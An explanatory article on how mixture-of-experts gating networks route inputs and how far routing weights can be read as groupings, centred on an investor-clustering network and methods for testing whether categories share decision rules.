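# Reading how a mixture-of-experts model groups its inputs from its gating network, and how far to trust the reading

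## What a gating network does and what people read from it

A mixture-of-experts model is a machine-learning model that contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a gating network, or gate, that sets how much each expert contributes to the answer for a given input. The design dates to *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts* (Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues, 1991). It is now a standard way to build large language models, because they can hold many experts and run only a few of them for each piece of text. Language model engineers usually call the gate a router.

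The gate outputs one number per expert, and anyone with access to the model can record these numbers. Researchers have used them to group speakers, investors, languages and tasks, taking similar numbers for two kinds of input as a sign that the model treats them alike. Others start from the experts, and *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that the single expert is a workable unit for interpreting a language model. How far any such reading holds depends on what the gate computes and how training shaped it.

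### From scores to an output

Write x for the input and fᵢ(x) for the output of expert i. The gate gives expert i a routing weight gᵢ(x), and the model's output is the weighted sum

y(x) = g₁(x)·f₁(x) + g₂(x)·f₂(x) + … + gₙ(x)·fₙ(x)

The routing weights are usually non-negative and sum to one, so the output is a weighted average of what the experts produce. To get the weights, the gate first computes a score sᵢ(x) for each expert. In the simplest case the score is linear: the gate multiplies each input feature by a learned coefficient and adds a constant. A function called the softmax then turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

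gᵢ(x) = exp(sᵢ(x)) / [exp(s₁(x)) + … + exp(sₙ(x))]

A hypothetical model predicts a building's electricity demand from the building's type and floor area, the hour and the outdoor temperature. For one office on a winter morning, its gate gives the three experts scores of 2, 1 and 0, and the experts predict 40, 10 and 100 kW.

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Routing weight | Expert's prediction | Weight × prediction |
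|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | 40 kW | 26.6 kW |
| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | 10 kW | 2.4 kW |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | 100 kW | 9.0 kW |
| Total | | 11.11 | 1.000 | | 38.1 kW |

An expert with a small routing weight can still contribute substantially to the prediction if its output is large. Expert 3, for example, has 9% of the weight but supplies almost a quarter of the prediction.

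The softmax never produces an exact zero, so every expert has to run on every input. Top-k routing avoids this by running only the k experts with the highest scores and rescaling their weights to sum to one. With k = 2, the weights above become 0.73 and 0.27 and the prediction falls to 31.9 kW. With k = 1, the prediction is expert 1's 40 kW. Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues (2017), in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, used this scheme in networks with up to thousands of experts. They pointed out that the output can jump when a small change in the input alters the ranking, but they had not seen this cause problems in practice.

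### What information reaches the gate

A gate is easiest to read when it receives only a category label and the experts receive the other features. The electricity gate would get "school" or "office", and the experts would get floor area, hour and temperature. Every school then has the same routing weights, and a table with one row per category describes the gate completely.

Nowlan and Hinton (1991), in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, built an early gate of this kind for a model that recognised ten vowels spoken by 75 people. The experts received formants, the resonance frequencies that distinguish one vowel from another, and the gate received only the speaker's identity. Barreau, Carlier and Challet (2019), in *Deep Prediction of Investor Interest*, gave the gate only the investor's identity. Ye, Zha and Ren (2022), in *Eliciting and Understanding Cross-Task Skills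 with Task-Level Mixture-of-Experts*, applied the idea to a language model with three experts in each of its 12 layers, whose router received only a vector representing the task. They found some experts strongly associated with classification tasks, some with extracting answers from a text and some with tasks that need world knowledge.

A gate can also receive the whole input. Two offices may then get different routing weights, and the same office may get different weights at noon and at midnight. The categories are no longer built into the gate, so the investigator supplies them afterwards, for instance by averaging the weights over all schools and over all offices.

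The choice between these arrangements affects which grouping appears. Nowlan and Hinton's vowel recordings gave two quite different groupings, neither of which is the "real" one. In a typical run with speaker identity as the gate's input, one expert took 27 of the 32 men and another took 13 of the 15 children. Of the women, 12 went to an expert of their own, eight joined most of the children and five joined most of the men. When the gate and the experts both received the formants, the system instead grouped the recordings by tongue position, and in every simulation a single expert handled all four front vowels.

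Large language models break text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and pass them through a stack of layers. At each layer, a vector called the hidden state represents the token in its context. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) writes the router as a matrix P, with one row for each expert, that multiplies the hidden state h to give the scores s = P·h. The router then applies top-k selection to these scores. Each layer that contains experts has its own router, which chooses experts separately for each token.

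Kimi K3, a language model that Moonshot AI released in July 2026, illustrates the scale. It has 896 experts, of which 16 are active at a time (Kimi, 2026). According to its model card, 92 of its 93 layers have experts, which makes 1,472 selections per token and about 1.5 million for a text of a thousand tokens. Each of these 92 layers also has two shared experts, which bypass the router and run on every token.

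According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), K3's router also replaces the softmax, passing each score separately through a sigmoid, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. It then adds a correction to each expert's score before picking the top 16, but leaves the correction out when it computes their weights. An expert can therefore be selected because of the correction and still get a low weight, so counting selections and averaging weights can give different results.

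Another problem is that categories such as "French" or "legal text" describe passages, while the router works on one token's hidden state at a time. Wang and colleagues put the word "apple" into an everyday sentence and into a programming context and recorded which experts gpt-oss-20b used. The two sets of experts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later layers, where the hidden state contains more information about the surrounding text.

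### Why the grouping might mean something

An investigator could group buildings or sentences without a gate, by running a clustering algorithm on their features. The case for reading the gate instead is that it trains together with the experts on the same prediction error, and this training pushes the gate to group inputs by which expert predicts them well.

The 1991 procedure makes the mechanism explicit. Let eᵢ be the squared error of expert i on one training case, and let E be the average of these errors, weighted by the routing weights. If training minimises E, the derivative with respect to expert i's score is

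∂E/∂sᵢ = gᵢ·(eᵢ − E)

Training moves each score in the direction that lowers E. Experts with errors below the weighted average therefore gain weight on that case, and those with errors above it lose weight. Suppose the office in the table actually used 42 kW. The squared errors are 4, 1,024 and 3,364, and their weighted average is about 556, so expert 1's score rises and the other two fall. The routing weight also scales how strongly each expert learns from the case, so an expert that receives most of the weight on certain inputs tends to get better at them.

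Jacobs and colleagues tried a close variant of this on four vowels that form two easily confused pairs. At first, all the experts moved towards the same compromise. Small differences in their errors then made them diverge. In the reported run, one expert specialised in the first pair and two others shared the second, although nothing in the training data marked the pairs.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, wrote that assigning inputs by how well the experts perform is "much better than simply clustering the input vectors". For example, a school and an office of equal size on the same street look alike to a clustering algorithm that ignores building type, but their demand differs sharply during the summer holidays, so training favors separating them if the gate can tell them apart. The paper reports no experiment comparing the two approaches.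 Hinton, Vinyals and Dean avoided gates in their own system because each expert's training set keeps changing with the performance of all the others, which makes training hard to spread over many machines. Instead, they clustered classes that a general model tended to predict together and trained a specialist on each cluster.

*Mixture of Experts Provably Detect and Learn the Latent Cluster Structure* (Kawata, Matsutani and colleagues, 2025) proves that a gate can learn to route inputs by cluster in a simplified case, where the data fall into clusters that each have their own function to learn. Different experts first become weakly aligned with different clusters' functions, and the gate then learns to send each cluster to the experts aligned with its function. A single ordinary network fails on the same problem. The setting makes the gate's task easier, because each cluster has its own average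 position in the input space, by which the gate can identify it, and training proceeds in separate phases instead of all at once.

The argument is weaker in real models, for two reasons. The first is that most are trained on the error of the combined output y, which raises the score of any expert whose prediction would move that output toward the target. In the electricity example, the combined prediction of 38.1 kW is too low, so training raises the score of every expert that predicts more than 38.1 kW. Expert 3 gets the largest increase, although its prediction of 100 kW was furthest from the truth. This error measure also makes the experts cancel one another's mistakes and tends to involve many of them in each case, which is why Jacobs and colleagues had rejected it. Under such training, two inputs may share a set of experts because the same blend suits them, even if no single expert is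 good at either.

The other weak point is the gate's limited flexibility. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts*, divide the input space into regions by which expert predicts best and study how closely a gate can follow the borders. If one expert is best inside a circle and another is best in the ring around it, a softmax gate with linear scores cannot match the division, even well away from the border.

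Wang and colleagues take this point further for language models. Because the router is a linear map, tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores, regardless of how well each expert would process them. Measurements on five trained models support this, and also show that tokens with very different hidden states sometimes get similar scores. They conclude that specialisation comes from how the model arranges its hidden states. Performance still matters, because the training signal also flows back through the gate and changes the hidden states. But this makes it hard to distinguish the effects of similarity and performance by looking only at the routing.

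### Load balancing

Unless something counteracts it, a gate tends to settle on a few experts. In the 1991 simulations, which used four or eight experts, all but two or three ended up with weights of practically zero on every case. Shazeer and colleagues describe the imbalance as "self-reinforcing" because the favoured experts train faster, so the gate selects them even more.

Load balancing pushes a model during training to spread inputs evenly over the experts. In Shazeer and colleagues' version, the training program adds up each expert's routing weights over a batch of inputs and penalises uneven totals. The penalty is the squared ratio of the totals' standard deviation to their mean, multiplied by a constant that the engineers tune. Totals of 60, 30 and 10 give a squared ratio of 0.38, and equal totals give zero. K3 instead sets the allocation from the distribution of the router's scores.

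Balancing the load across experts avoids wasted capacity. It also prevents delays in large models, which spread their experts across many processors, because an overloaded processor holds up the rest. Some of the routing an investigator sees is therefore a result of balancing.

### Three claims about the same numbers

Suppose the electricity gate gives schools and offices almost identical average weights, and hospitals very different ones. Someone reading the gate might make any of three claims, each stronger than the last.

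The routing claim is that the gate sends schools and offices to the same experts. It concerns only the routing weights, so we can settle it by examining them, given enough inputs and a sensible measure of similarity. *Task-Conditioned Routing Signatures in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) supports a similar claim for four task categories. Prompts from the same category had routing similarities of 0.83 to 0.85, compared with roughly 0.58 to 0.64 for prompts from different categories, and load balancing alone would not produce this gap.

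The rule claim is that the model applies the same decision rule to schools and offices. A decision rule is the mapping from features to output that holds for a category, such as how predicted demand rises as the temperature drops. If the gate receives only the building type and the experts don't receive it, equal gate weights for schools and offices mean that the model applies the same rule to both, because the type can affect the output only through the gate. If the experts also receive the type, equal weights no longer imply the same rule, because one expert can contain two rules, such as heating that stops at three o'clock for schools and at six for offices.

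*RouterInterp* (2026) generates verbal descriptions of what sends tokens to each expert in a language model. These descriptions were often lists of unrelated features joined by "or", so two categories could share an expert because each matches a different feature on the list.

The organisation claim is that the model's internal computation is divided by building type, with one part for schools and offices and another for hospitals. This is true only if building type itself determines the division, rather than something correlated with it, such as floor area, and if the division affects how the model reaches its predictions. Wang and colleagues found that in deeper layers, unrelated texts can activate almost the same experts while the model is reading a prompt, so a language model may handle different subjects differently without using different experts.

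*A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* (2026) compared models trained in the ordinary way, models trained with load balancing, and models trained with an added pressure to match tasks to experts. Only the last group showed a clear match between tasks and experts, but all three reached comparable accuracy. A model can evidently learn several tasks well without dividing its experts among them.

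## Training a model whose gate takes the categories as its input

Barreau and colleagues designed the Experts Network to show which investors trade alike. They observed that investors with the same information act differently. When a price falls, some buy because they expect a recovery, and others stay away because they expect a further fall. They assumed that the investors in a market follow a small but unknown number of decision rules, which they called strategies. The network has to learn the rules and, at the same time, which investors follow each one.

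### One row for each investor

The gate receives only the investor's identity, a. The experts receive the features x of the case at hand, such as the price and volatility of an asset, but not the identity. The prediction is

f(x|a) = p(1|a)·f₁(x) + p(2|a)·f₂(x) + … + p(n|a)·fₙ(x)

where p(i|a) is the routing weight of expert i, which depends only on the investor. As in the electricity example, equal weights therefore support a rule claim as well as a routing claim.

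Barreau and colleagues describe p(i|a) as the probability that investor a belongs to expert i. But the network never picks one expert at random, so weights of 0.5 and 0.5 mean a blend of two rules, not uncertainty about which one the investor follows.

The gate stores a vector of learned numbers for each investor and each expert. An expert's score for an investor is the dot product of their two vectors (the sum of the products of matching entries), and a softmax turns the scores into weights. The vectors start out random, so they initially contain no information about which investors resemble each other.

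After training, passing each investor's identity through the gate once produces the attribution table, which has one row per investor, one column per expert and a routing weight in each cell. An investor's weights are the same on every day, so the table cannot show a change of strategy. An investor who switched strategies halfway through the period would get a single row that is a compromise between the two.

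### Two penalties that shape the table

The main training loss is the error of the combined prediction, which does not guarantee a useful table. Barreau and colleagues noticed that the network may give every investor equal weights on all experts. All rows are then identical, and the network makes the same prediction for any two investors with the same features. To prevent this, they added a penalty on the entropy of each row, a measure of how evenly the row spreads its weight:

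L_entropy = average over the batch of −[p(1|a)·log p(1|a) + … + p(n|a)·log p(n|a)]

A batch is the set of training cases the program processes in one step. With three experts, a row of equal weights has an entropy of 1.10, a row of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39, and a row with all its weight on one expert has an entropy of 0.

They also found that a few experts tend to learn the same strategy, which makes it ambiguous where an investor belongs. The specialisation loss penalises correlation between experts:

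L_spec = Σ wᵢⱼ·ρᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ = p̄ᵢ·p̄ⱼ / Σ p̄ₖ·p̄ₗ

Both sums run over all pairs of different experts. ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between the predictions of experts i and j over the batch, and p̄ᵢ is the average routing weight of expert i. The factors wᵢⱼ concentrate the penalty on experts with large average weights. If three experts have average weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, experts 1 and 2 account for two-thirds of the penalty, experts 1 and 3 for 22%, and experts 2 and 3 for 11%. Training minimises the prediction error plus the two penalties, each multiplied by a constant that the investigator chooses.

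The specialisation loss can also distort the result. It penalises the signed correlation between experts' predictions, so training can lower the loss further by making two experts contradict each other, even if the real strategies are similar. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) penalises the squared correlation instead, which is lowest when the predictions are uncorrelated.

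Barreau and colleagues report no runs with one of the penalties removed. Wang, Mu and colleagues report such runs for a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. Its gate receives the text of the question rather than an identity, and a third penalty balances the load across the experts. They trained five-expert versions on questions from Reddit, once with each combination of penalties.

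| Penalties | Evenness of weights for one question (1 = equal) | Evenness over the batch (1 = equal) | Correlation between experts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.991 | 0.993 | 0.556 | 70.67% |
| Entropy | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.743 | 70.24% |
| Entropy and balance | 0.087 | 0.984 | 0.782 | 71.39% |
| Entropy, balance and correlation | 0.200 | 0.986 | 0.011 | 69.62% |

Without penalties, the routing weights were almost equal, as Barreau and colleagues had observed. With the entropy penalty alone, the model sent every question to the same expert. With the balance penalty added, it divided the questions sharply among experts that behaved almost alike. On the category it mostly received, an expert was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the average expert. The correlation penalty raised this advantage to 5.77 points. A sharp attribution table is therefore weak evidence that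 the experts differ.

### A test with known groups

To check whether the network can find real groups, Barreau and colleagues generated data with known groups. They created 500 investors and 100,000 cases, where each case is a vector x of five random features. The probability that an investor is interested in the asset is σ(w·x), where w is the investor's weight vector and σ is the sigmoid function. Each investor belongs to one of three groups, and w is the group's weight vector plus a small individual deviation.

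| Group | Share of investors | Share of cases | Cases per investor | Weight vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High activity | about 10% | about 70% | about 1,400 | (5, 5, 0, 0, −5) |
| Medium activity | about 40% | about 20% | about 100 | (−5, 0, 5, 5, 0) |
| Low activity | about 50% | about 10% | about 40 | (−5, 0, 5, 0, 5) |

The medium and low rules are hard to tell apart. Their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.67, so they favour the same answer in about 73% of cases. The high and low rules agree in only 27% of cases. A low-activity investor also has only about 28 training cases, too few to learn an individual rule from scratch, so the network has to pool investors who behave alike.

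The table below gives accuracy on the 10,000 test cases. The last row is for a predictor that uses the true probabilities. It still makes errors because the outcomes are partly random.

| Number of experts | All cases | High activity | Medium activity | Low activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.56% | 80.39% | 48.67% | 38.72% |
| 2 | 90.86% | 91.66% | 87.32% | 82.71% |
| 3 | 93.06% | 92.97% | 93.47% | 93.89% |
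| 10 | 93.16% | 93.12% | 93.36% | 93.89% |
| 100 | 93.04% | 92.96% | 93.41% | 93.89% |
| 16 (most accurate version) | 93.47% | 93.56% | 93.09% | 93.17% |
| True probabilities | 93.71% | 93.75% | 93.52% | 94.82% |

With one expert, the network mostly learned the rule of the high-activity group, which supplies most of the cases. With two, it wrongly merged the medium- and low-activity groups. Overall accuracy was only about two points lower than with three experts, but accuracy for the low-activity group was eleven points lower. Anyone who chooses the number of experts by overall accuracy could therefore miss a group that has many members but few cases.

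Extra experts did no harm. The results for 3, 10 and 100 experts differ by less than the sampling error (about a quarter of a point for a test set of this size). Barreau and colleagues attribute this to the specialisation loss and recommend using more experts than the expected number of groups.

The gated model was not much more accurate than other methods that use the investor's identity. An ordinary neural network that received the identity together with the features reached 93.19%, and gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, reached 92.41%. But the groups of investors were easier to read from the gated model. Barreau and colleagues mapped the investor vectors from both neural networks in two dimensions. The medium and low groups overlapped in the ordinary network, while the most accurate Experts Network separated them with only a few investors out of place.

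### The price of a clean table

The most accurate version had a noisy attribution table. Its rows showed three broad patterns, but investors from the same group spread their weight over several experts. The version with 100 experts had a much cleaner table. Almost every investor had nearly all their weight on one of three experts, with an average above 99%, and only one low-activity investor ended up in the medium group. Barreau and colleagues set a stronger entropy penalty in this version, and they say the cleaner table came "at the expense of some performance".

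It is unclear how much of the 0.43-point accuracy gap comes from the penalty, because the two versions also differ in other ways. The experts in the most accurate version have three hidden layers and those in the 100-expert version have none, and the batch sizes and learning rates are different.

The more accurate version gained only on the high-activity investors and did slightly worse on the other two groups. It may have gained by learning how individual investors deviate from their group's rule. High-activity investors have about 980 training cases each, which is enough to learn something about these deviations, and a row can represent them only by blending several experts. If this explanation is right, some of the apparent noise in the table was real information about individuals.

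Wang, Mu and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they kept the architecture and training data fixed. Their penalties lowered accuracy on the Reddit questions from 72.88% to 70.18%, averaged over three runs. On a larger collection of preferences, accuracy fell from 84.82% to 83.78%. They trace the drop on Reddit mainly to two broad categories of question, where the expert with the largest weight was often not the best. Accuracy does not always fall, however. In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, models trained to match tasks to experts were typically slightly more accurate than the others when they had more experts.

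A clean table is thus partly a product of the entropy penalty. In the synthetic test, we know that the three groups exist, so we can confirm that the clean table is nearly correct. In real data, a strong enough penalty could push each investor towards a single expert even if behaviour varied smoothly across investors. As a precaution, we can train the model with several penalty strengths and check whether the same investors stay together. Investors with similar blends of experts also form a group, so this check works even when the rows are not sharp.

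Barreau and colleagues also write that the gate's initial values have a "major impact" on performance. They explain that the weights must start out fairly even so that training can try many arrangements for each category before settling on one. They therefore draw the investor and expert vectors from a normal distribution. Ye and colleagues had similar difficulties with their task-level router. Their model scored 40.93% with a plain softmax and 53.14% with a variant that adds random noise to the router's scores and makes sharper choices. They gained almost two more points by starting from equal weights and sharpening them gradually.

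Neither paper reports how often two investors or two tasks end up in the same group when training starts from different random values. Without this, it is hard to know which parts of a table would stay the same in a second run.

### Strategy or trading frequency

The first real dataset covers private investors who traded shares of the Spanish telecommunications company Telefónica between January 2000 and October 2007. Barreau and colleagues selected the 308 who had bought shares more than 20 times by the end of 2005, and predicted which days each would buy. Because only 2.7% of cases are purchases, they measured average precision, which is high when a model ranks days with a purchase above days without one. A random ranking scores about the proportion of days with a purchase. In the last ten months of the data, a network with four experts scored 6.45% and gradient boosting scored 5.35%. Ranking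 investors by how often they had bought in the training period scored 2.49%.

In the attribution table, one group of investors has all its weight on a single expert, a second combines that expert with two others, and a third combines two different experts. Members of the three groups trade on 2.1%, 5.5% and 13.9% of days respectively.

This difference suggests a simpler explanation, that the gate may have sorted investors by how often they buy rather than by how they respond to the market. Suppose that all investors react to prices in the same way, but some are more inclined to buy on any given day. The log-odds of a purchase (the logarithm of its odds) rise by about 1 between 2.1% and 5.5%, and by about 1 again between 5.5% and 13.9%. Three copies of one rule with different constants would therefore produce these frequencies. The mixed rows of the second group also fit this explanation.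 A blend with 71% of its weight on an expert that predicts a purchase 2.1% of the time, and 29% on one that predicts a purchase 13.9% of the time, predicts a purchase 5.5% of the time.

The training data also favored sorting investors this way. In the training period, ranking them by buying frequency alone gave an average precision of 9.68%, while only 2.7% of the examples were purchases. The experts can learn something about frequency from the investor's past position in the share, which they receive as input. But Barreau and colleagues rescaled these positions separately for each investor, which removes some of the differences between investors.

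They reply to the objection, in effect, with a permutation test. They shuffled the values of one group of features at a time, a hundred times per group, and measured how much the average precision changed. If a rule depends on a feature, shuffling that feature's values should make the predictions worse. They applied the test to the most frequent trader in each group of traders.

| Shuffled features | Low activity | Medium activity | High activity |
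|---|---|---|---|
| Investor's past position | −37.4% | −43.1% | −23.7% |
| Trading volume | −18.6% | +10.6% | −19.9% |
| Volatility | −22.8% | −4.5% | −2.1% |
| Price trend | −9.0% | −2.4% | −3.7% |
| Price momentum | +1.7% | +4.3% | −13.5% |
| Other | −0.7% | +8.3% | +0.2% |

The three investors seem to depend on different information. Volatility matters for the low-activity investor but hardly at all for the other two, and momentum matters only for the high-activity one. A difference in frequency alone would not obviously produce this pattern, because adding a constant to the log-odds does not change how a model ranks one investor's days.

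Each column describes only one person, and the test doesn't show how much two investors from the same group differ, so we cannot tell whether the columns reflect groups or individuals. The most frequent trader is also an unusual member of the low-activity group. For the medium-activity investor, shuffling the volume data improved the predictions by 10.6%, which suggests that changes of about ten percent can arise by chance or from overfitting.

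A stronger test would repeat the calculation for all 308 investors and compare the differences within groups with those between groups. The model could also add a separate constant for each investor to its output. The gate would then no longer have to encode how often each investor buys, so any remaining groups would be better evidence of different strategies.

The second real dataset comes from BNP Paribas, the bank where Barreau and Carlier worked. It covers 1,422 investors who asked the bank for prices on more than 20,000 corporate bonds in 2017 and 2018. The investors formed four clusters, which again differed in activity. The largest cluster was twice as active as the least active one, and the other two were in between. Barreau and colleagues give no prediction scores for this dataset. They cite the low specialisation loss, which indicates negatively correlated experts, as confirmation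 that the network found distinct patterns of behaviour. But training minimises this loss, so it would tend to be low in any case.

### New investors and later models

The table has no row for an investor who joins the market after training. Barreau and colleagues acknowledge that their network cannot easily handle new investors, because it would have to learn each one's vector from scratch.

To add a category, later models keep the trained experts fixed and learn only a new row. Omi, Caccia and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Individual Behavior at Scale*, gave a network that predicts human chess moves a routing row of 256 numbers for each of 47,864 players. The rows raised the network's accuracy from 54.4% to 59.0%. They added new players this way, fitting a row to 100 of each player's games.

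Omi and colleagues also tested whether a row describes its player. They fitted a second row to a separate set of 100 games and searched all the rows for the closest match. This was the right player in 94.4% of cases. For players the model had not seen in training, it was right in 87.6% of cases, among 10,000 candidates. When they split the games of 50 players into many parts, rows from the same player were far more similar than rows from different players. Barreau and colleagues have no such check. The tests by Omi and colleagues show that a row is reproducible as long as the experts stay the same, but a newly trained set of experts might still group the players differently.

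The rows in this chess model are harder to interpret than those of the Experts Network, because they mix the experts' parameters and not their predictions. Each expert is an adapter, a small addition to a layer of the network, in the form of a product of two matrices, A·Bᵀ. The model averages the A matrices and the B matrices separately before multiplying them. With weights of 0.5 on two adapters, the result is

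¼·(A₁B₁ᵀ + A₁B₂ᵀ + A₂B₁ᵀ + A₂B₂ᵀ)

Half of this sum consists of cross terms that belong to neither adapter, so a player with equal weights on two experts does not follow an even blend of two rules. *Combining Modular Skills in Multitask Learning* (2022) also mixes parameters, using a learned table with one row per task and one column per skill.

Some models of human preferences still use the original formula. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) averages several shared reward functions, using non-negative weights that sum to one and depend only on the user. The reward functions depend only on the question and the answer. For a new user, only the weights need fitting. On a dataset with participants from 75 countries, *LoRe* predicted 71.0% of new users' preferences from about four examples each, compared with 61.0% for a single reward function shared by everyone.

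Bose and colleagues treat the weights as a flexible description of each person, and present this as an advantage over fixed user categories. They use no entropy or correlation penalty and do not try to sort people into groups. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) uses the same method to represent the members of a simulated jury. According to *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026), several recent methods also combine common factors with individual coefficients.

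Gates that receive only part of the input have also appeared in physics. In *Mixture of neural operator experts for learning boundary conditions and model selection* (2025), the gate receives a location in space and the experts receive the physical quantity that they transform. The gate divided a two-dimensional test problem asymmetrically when it received the coordinates as plain angles, but symmetrically, matching the problem, when it received their sines and cosines. Encoding may also affect how a gate divides inputs by any category that has an internal order or structure, such as a credit rating or a region.

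Later work also compared learned groupings with random ones, a control missing from the 2019 experiments. Ye and colleagues assigned tasks to experts at random before training and kept the assignment fixed. With one expert per layer, this version scored 47.27% on the training tasks, and the learned router scored 50.52%. But a random assignment with two experts per layer scored 50.44%, with twice the computation. Good predictions are not enough to show that a learned grouping is meaningful, because experts adapt to whatever tasks they receive and a model can perform well with an arbitrary assignment.

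Random routing does worse if it changes with every example. In *Multi-Head Adapter Routing for Cross-Task Generalization* (2022), a model that routed each example at random, regardless of its task, did no better than a single adapter shared by all tasks. Models with learned tables scored two to three points higher.

None of these models can place a new investor, player or user it has no data on. For these cases, Barreau and colleagues suggest giving the gate a broader category already in the training data, such as the investor's sector or region. A new pension fund would then get the row for pension funds. They warn, however, that this may make the predictions worse, because different sectors do not necessarily have different decision rules.

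## Choosing categories and checking that each has its own decision rule

A gate that receives a sector instead of an identity has a single row for all pension funds, whether or not they behave alike. The other categories that Barreau and colleagues suggest, such as a bond's credit grade or its issuer's industry, have the same problem. Any of these would produce a complete attribution table, but the researchers note that chosen categories "do not necessarily have distinct decision rules".

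Categories and rules can fail to match in three ways. Two categories may share one rule, as when insurers and pension funds trade alike. One category may contain several rules. Or some of a category's inputs may have no rule of their own, as when a digit means the same in a German text as in a Korean one. When categories share a rule, the main problem is wasted data, because a model of each category learns from a small sample what it could learn from a larger one. A mixed category distorts the reading more, because its row may describe none of its members.

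### A category that mixes two rules

In a hypothetical example, investors from four categories each decide whether to buy a share after its price has fallen. Expert 1 has learned from category A to predict a purchase with probability 0.9, and expert 2 has learned from category B to predict one with probability 0.1.

| Category | True probability of buying | Routing weights | Predicted probability |
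|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 for every member | (1, 0) | 0.9 |
| B | 0.1 for every member | (0, 1) | 0.1 |
| C | 0.9 for half the members, 0.1 for the other half | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |
| D | 0.5 for every member | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Categories C and D have the same row and the same prediction, so nothing in the attribution table distinguishes them. The difference appears when we split each category by member and measure the loss. If the true probability is p and the model predicts q, the expected loss per decision is

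L(p, q) = −p·ln q − (1 − p)·ln(1 − q)

in nats, the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms. With a prediction of 0.5, the loss is 0.693 nats for both categories. Now let each member have its own row. Half of C's members move to (1, 0) and the other half to (0, 1), and the loss for C falls to 0.325. D's members all keep the weights (0.5, 0.5), and their loss stays at 0.693.

The result depends on how we split. If we divide C's members into two groups at random, each group still contains both kinds of investor and the loss barely changes. So a split that brings no improvement rules out only a difference between those two groups. D's members might each follow two rules, buying when they have cash to invest and holding back when they don't. A split by member would miss this.

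With real data, splitting can also increase the loss, because each part has fewer cases to learn from. Estimating one probability from n decisions adds roughly 1/(2n) nats to the loss on each new decision, or 0.025 nats with 20 decisions per member. This is much less than the 0.368 nats gained by splitting C, but it makes splitting D slightly harmful. If C's members instead bought with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, splitting C would gain only 0.005 nats, which would outweigh the added loss only with more than about 100 decisions per member. With less data, the test would result in keeping C whole even though it contains two rules.

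### Testing each category's model on the others

A fuller check looks for shared rules as well as mixed ones:

1. Hold out the latest data from each category and train a separate model on the rest.
2. Test every model on every category's held-out data. The results form a matrix with one row per training category and one column per test category.
3. Train a pooled model on all the categories together and test it on the same data.
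4. Split each category by member, region or any other available variable, and keep the split if the loss on held-out data falls.
5. Merge two categories if each one's model predicts the other about as well as the other's own model does. Then train on the merged data to confirm that nothing is lost.

For the four categories above, with plenty of data, the matrix of losses looks like this:

| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C | Tested on D |
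|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.325 | 2.083 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| B | 2.083 | 0.325 | 1.204 | 1.204 |
| C | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| D | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| All four | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

A and B clearly have their own rules, because each one's own model does much better on it than any other model does. But C and D look identical in the matrix, and someone who relied on it alone would merge them. Splits should therefore come before mergers. Once we split C, half of its members can join A and the other half can join B.

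Barreau and colleagues computed a matrix of this kind before they built their network. They used five months of requests for bond prices at BNP Paribas to predict which bonds an investor would want to buy or sell, training a gradient boosting model for each sector that had enough data. They put the remaining investors, mainly companies in industries such as cars, media and telecommunications, into a category called "Others". This category is probably mixed, since its members have little in common except that their sectors were too small.

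Some sectors were hard to predict even for a model trained on their own data, notably pension funds and the asset managers of private banks. Broker-dealers, and to some extent central banks, were relatively easy. No model predicted every sector well, and Barreau and colleagues conclude that investors in different sectors follow different strategies.

Uneven scores for one model are only weak evidence of this, because some sectors may behave more randomly than others. In the example above, even a model that predicted every true probability exactly would have a loss of 0.325 on A and 0.693 on D. It is safer to compare scores within a column, where different models are tested on the same held-out data. If a sector's own model clearly beats all the others on that sector's data, the sector probably has a pattern of its own.

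For some sectors, though, the pooled model predicted better than the model trained only on that sector. Barreau and colleagues infer that grouping sectors suitably would improve predictions for some of them, which fits their assumption that investors share a limited number of strategies. But the pooled model also had more data, which could explain its advantage even if the sectors share no decision rule.

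*Detecting Toxic Flow* (2023) describes such a case. The task was to predict which client trades were toxic, meaning likely to lose the broker money. For all but one client, one of the prediction methods did significantly better with a single model for all clients than with a separate model for that client. The paper attributes this to the additional data. The pooled model could still treat clients differently, because its inputs included features such as each client's cash and inventory. Without the client-specific features, its ability to predict the first client's toxic trades fell by close to 20%.

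Two controls help to separate the effect of a shared rule from the effect of a larger sample. First, we can train the pooled model on a random subset of the pooled data no larger than the sector's own training set. If it still matches the sector's own model, the quantity of data cannot be the reason. Second, we can leave the sector out of the pooled training data, as *Bayesian nonparametric cross-study validation of prediction methods* (2015) does when it tests models on data from separate scientific studies. If a model trained only on the other sectors can predict this one, the rule it learned from them applies here too.

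That paper also clusters the studies by their scores and suggests training new models on the combined studies in a cluster. But it warns that two studies can end up in different clusters because their measurement techniques or input distributions differ. Likewise, two sectors could look different because one trades mostly in volatile bonds, even if both would react to any given bond in the same way. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) makes a similar point about algorithms that sort institutions into groups and train a model for each group. The distances these algorithms estimate can reflect sample size, random noise or incomplete training as well as real differences.

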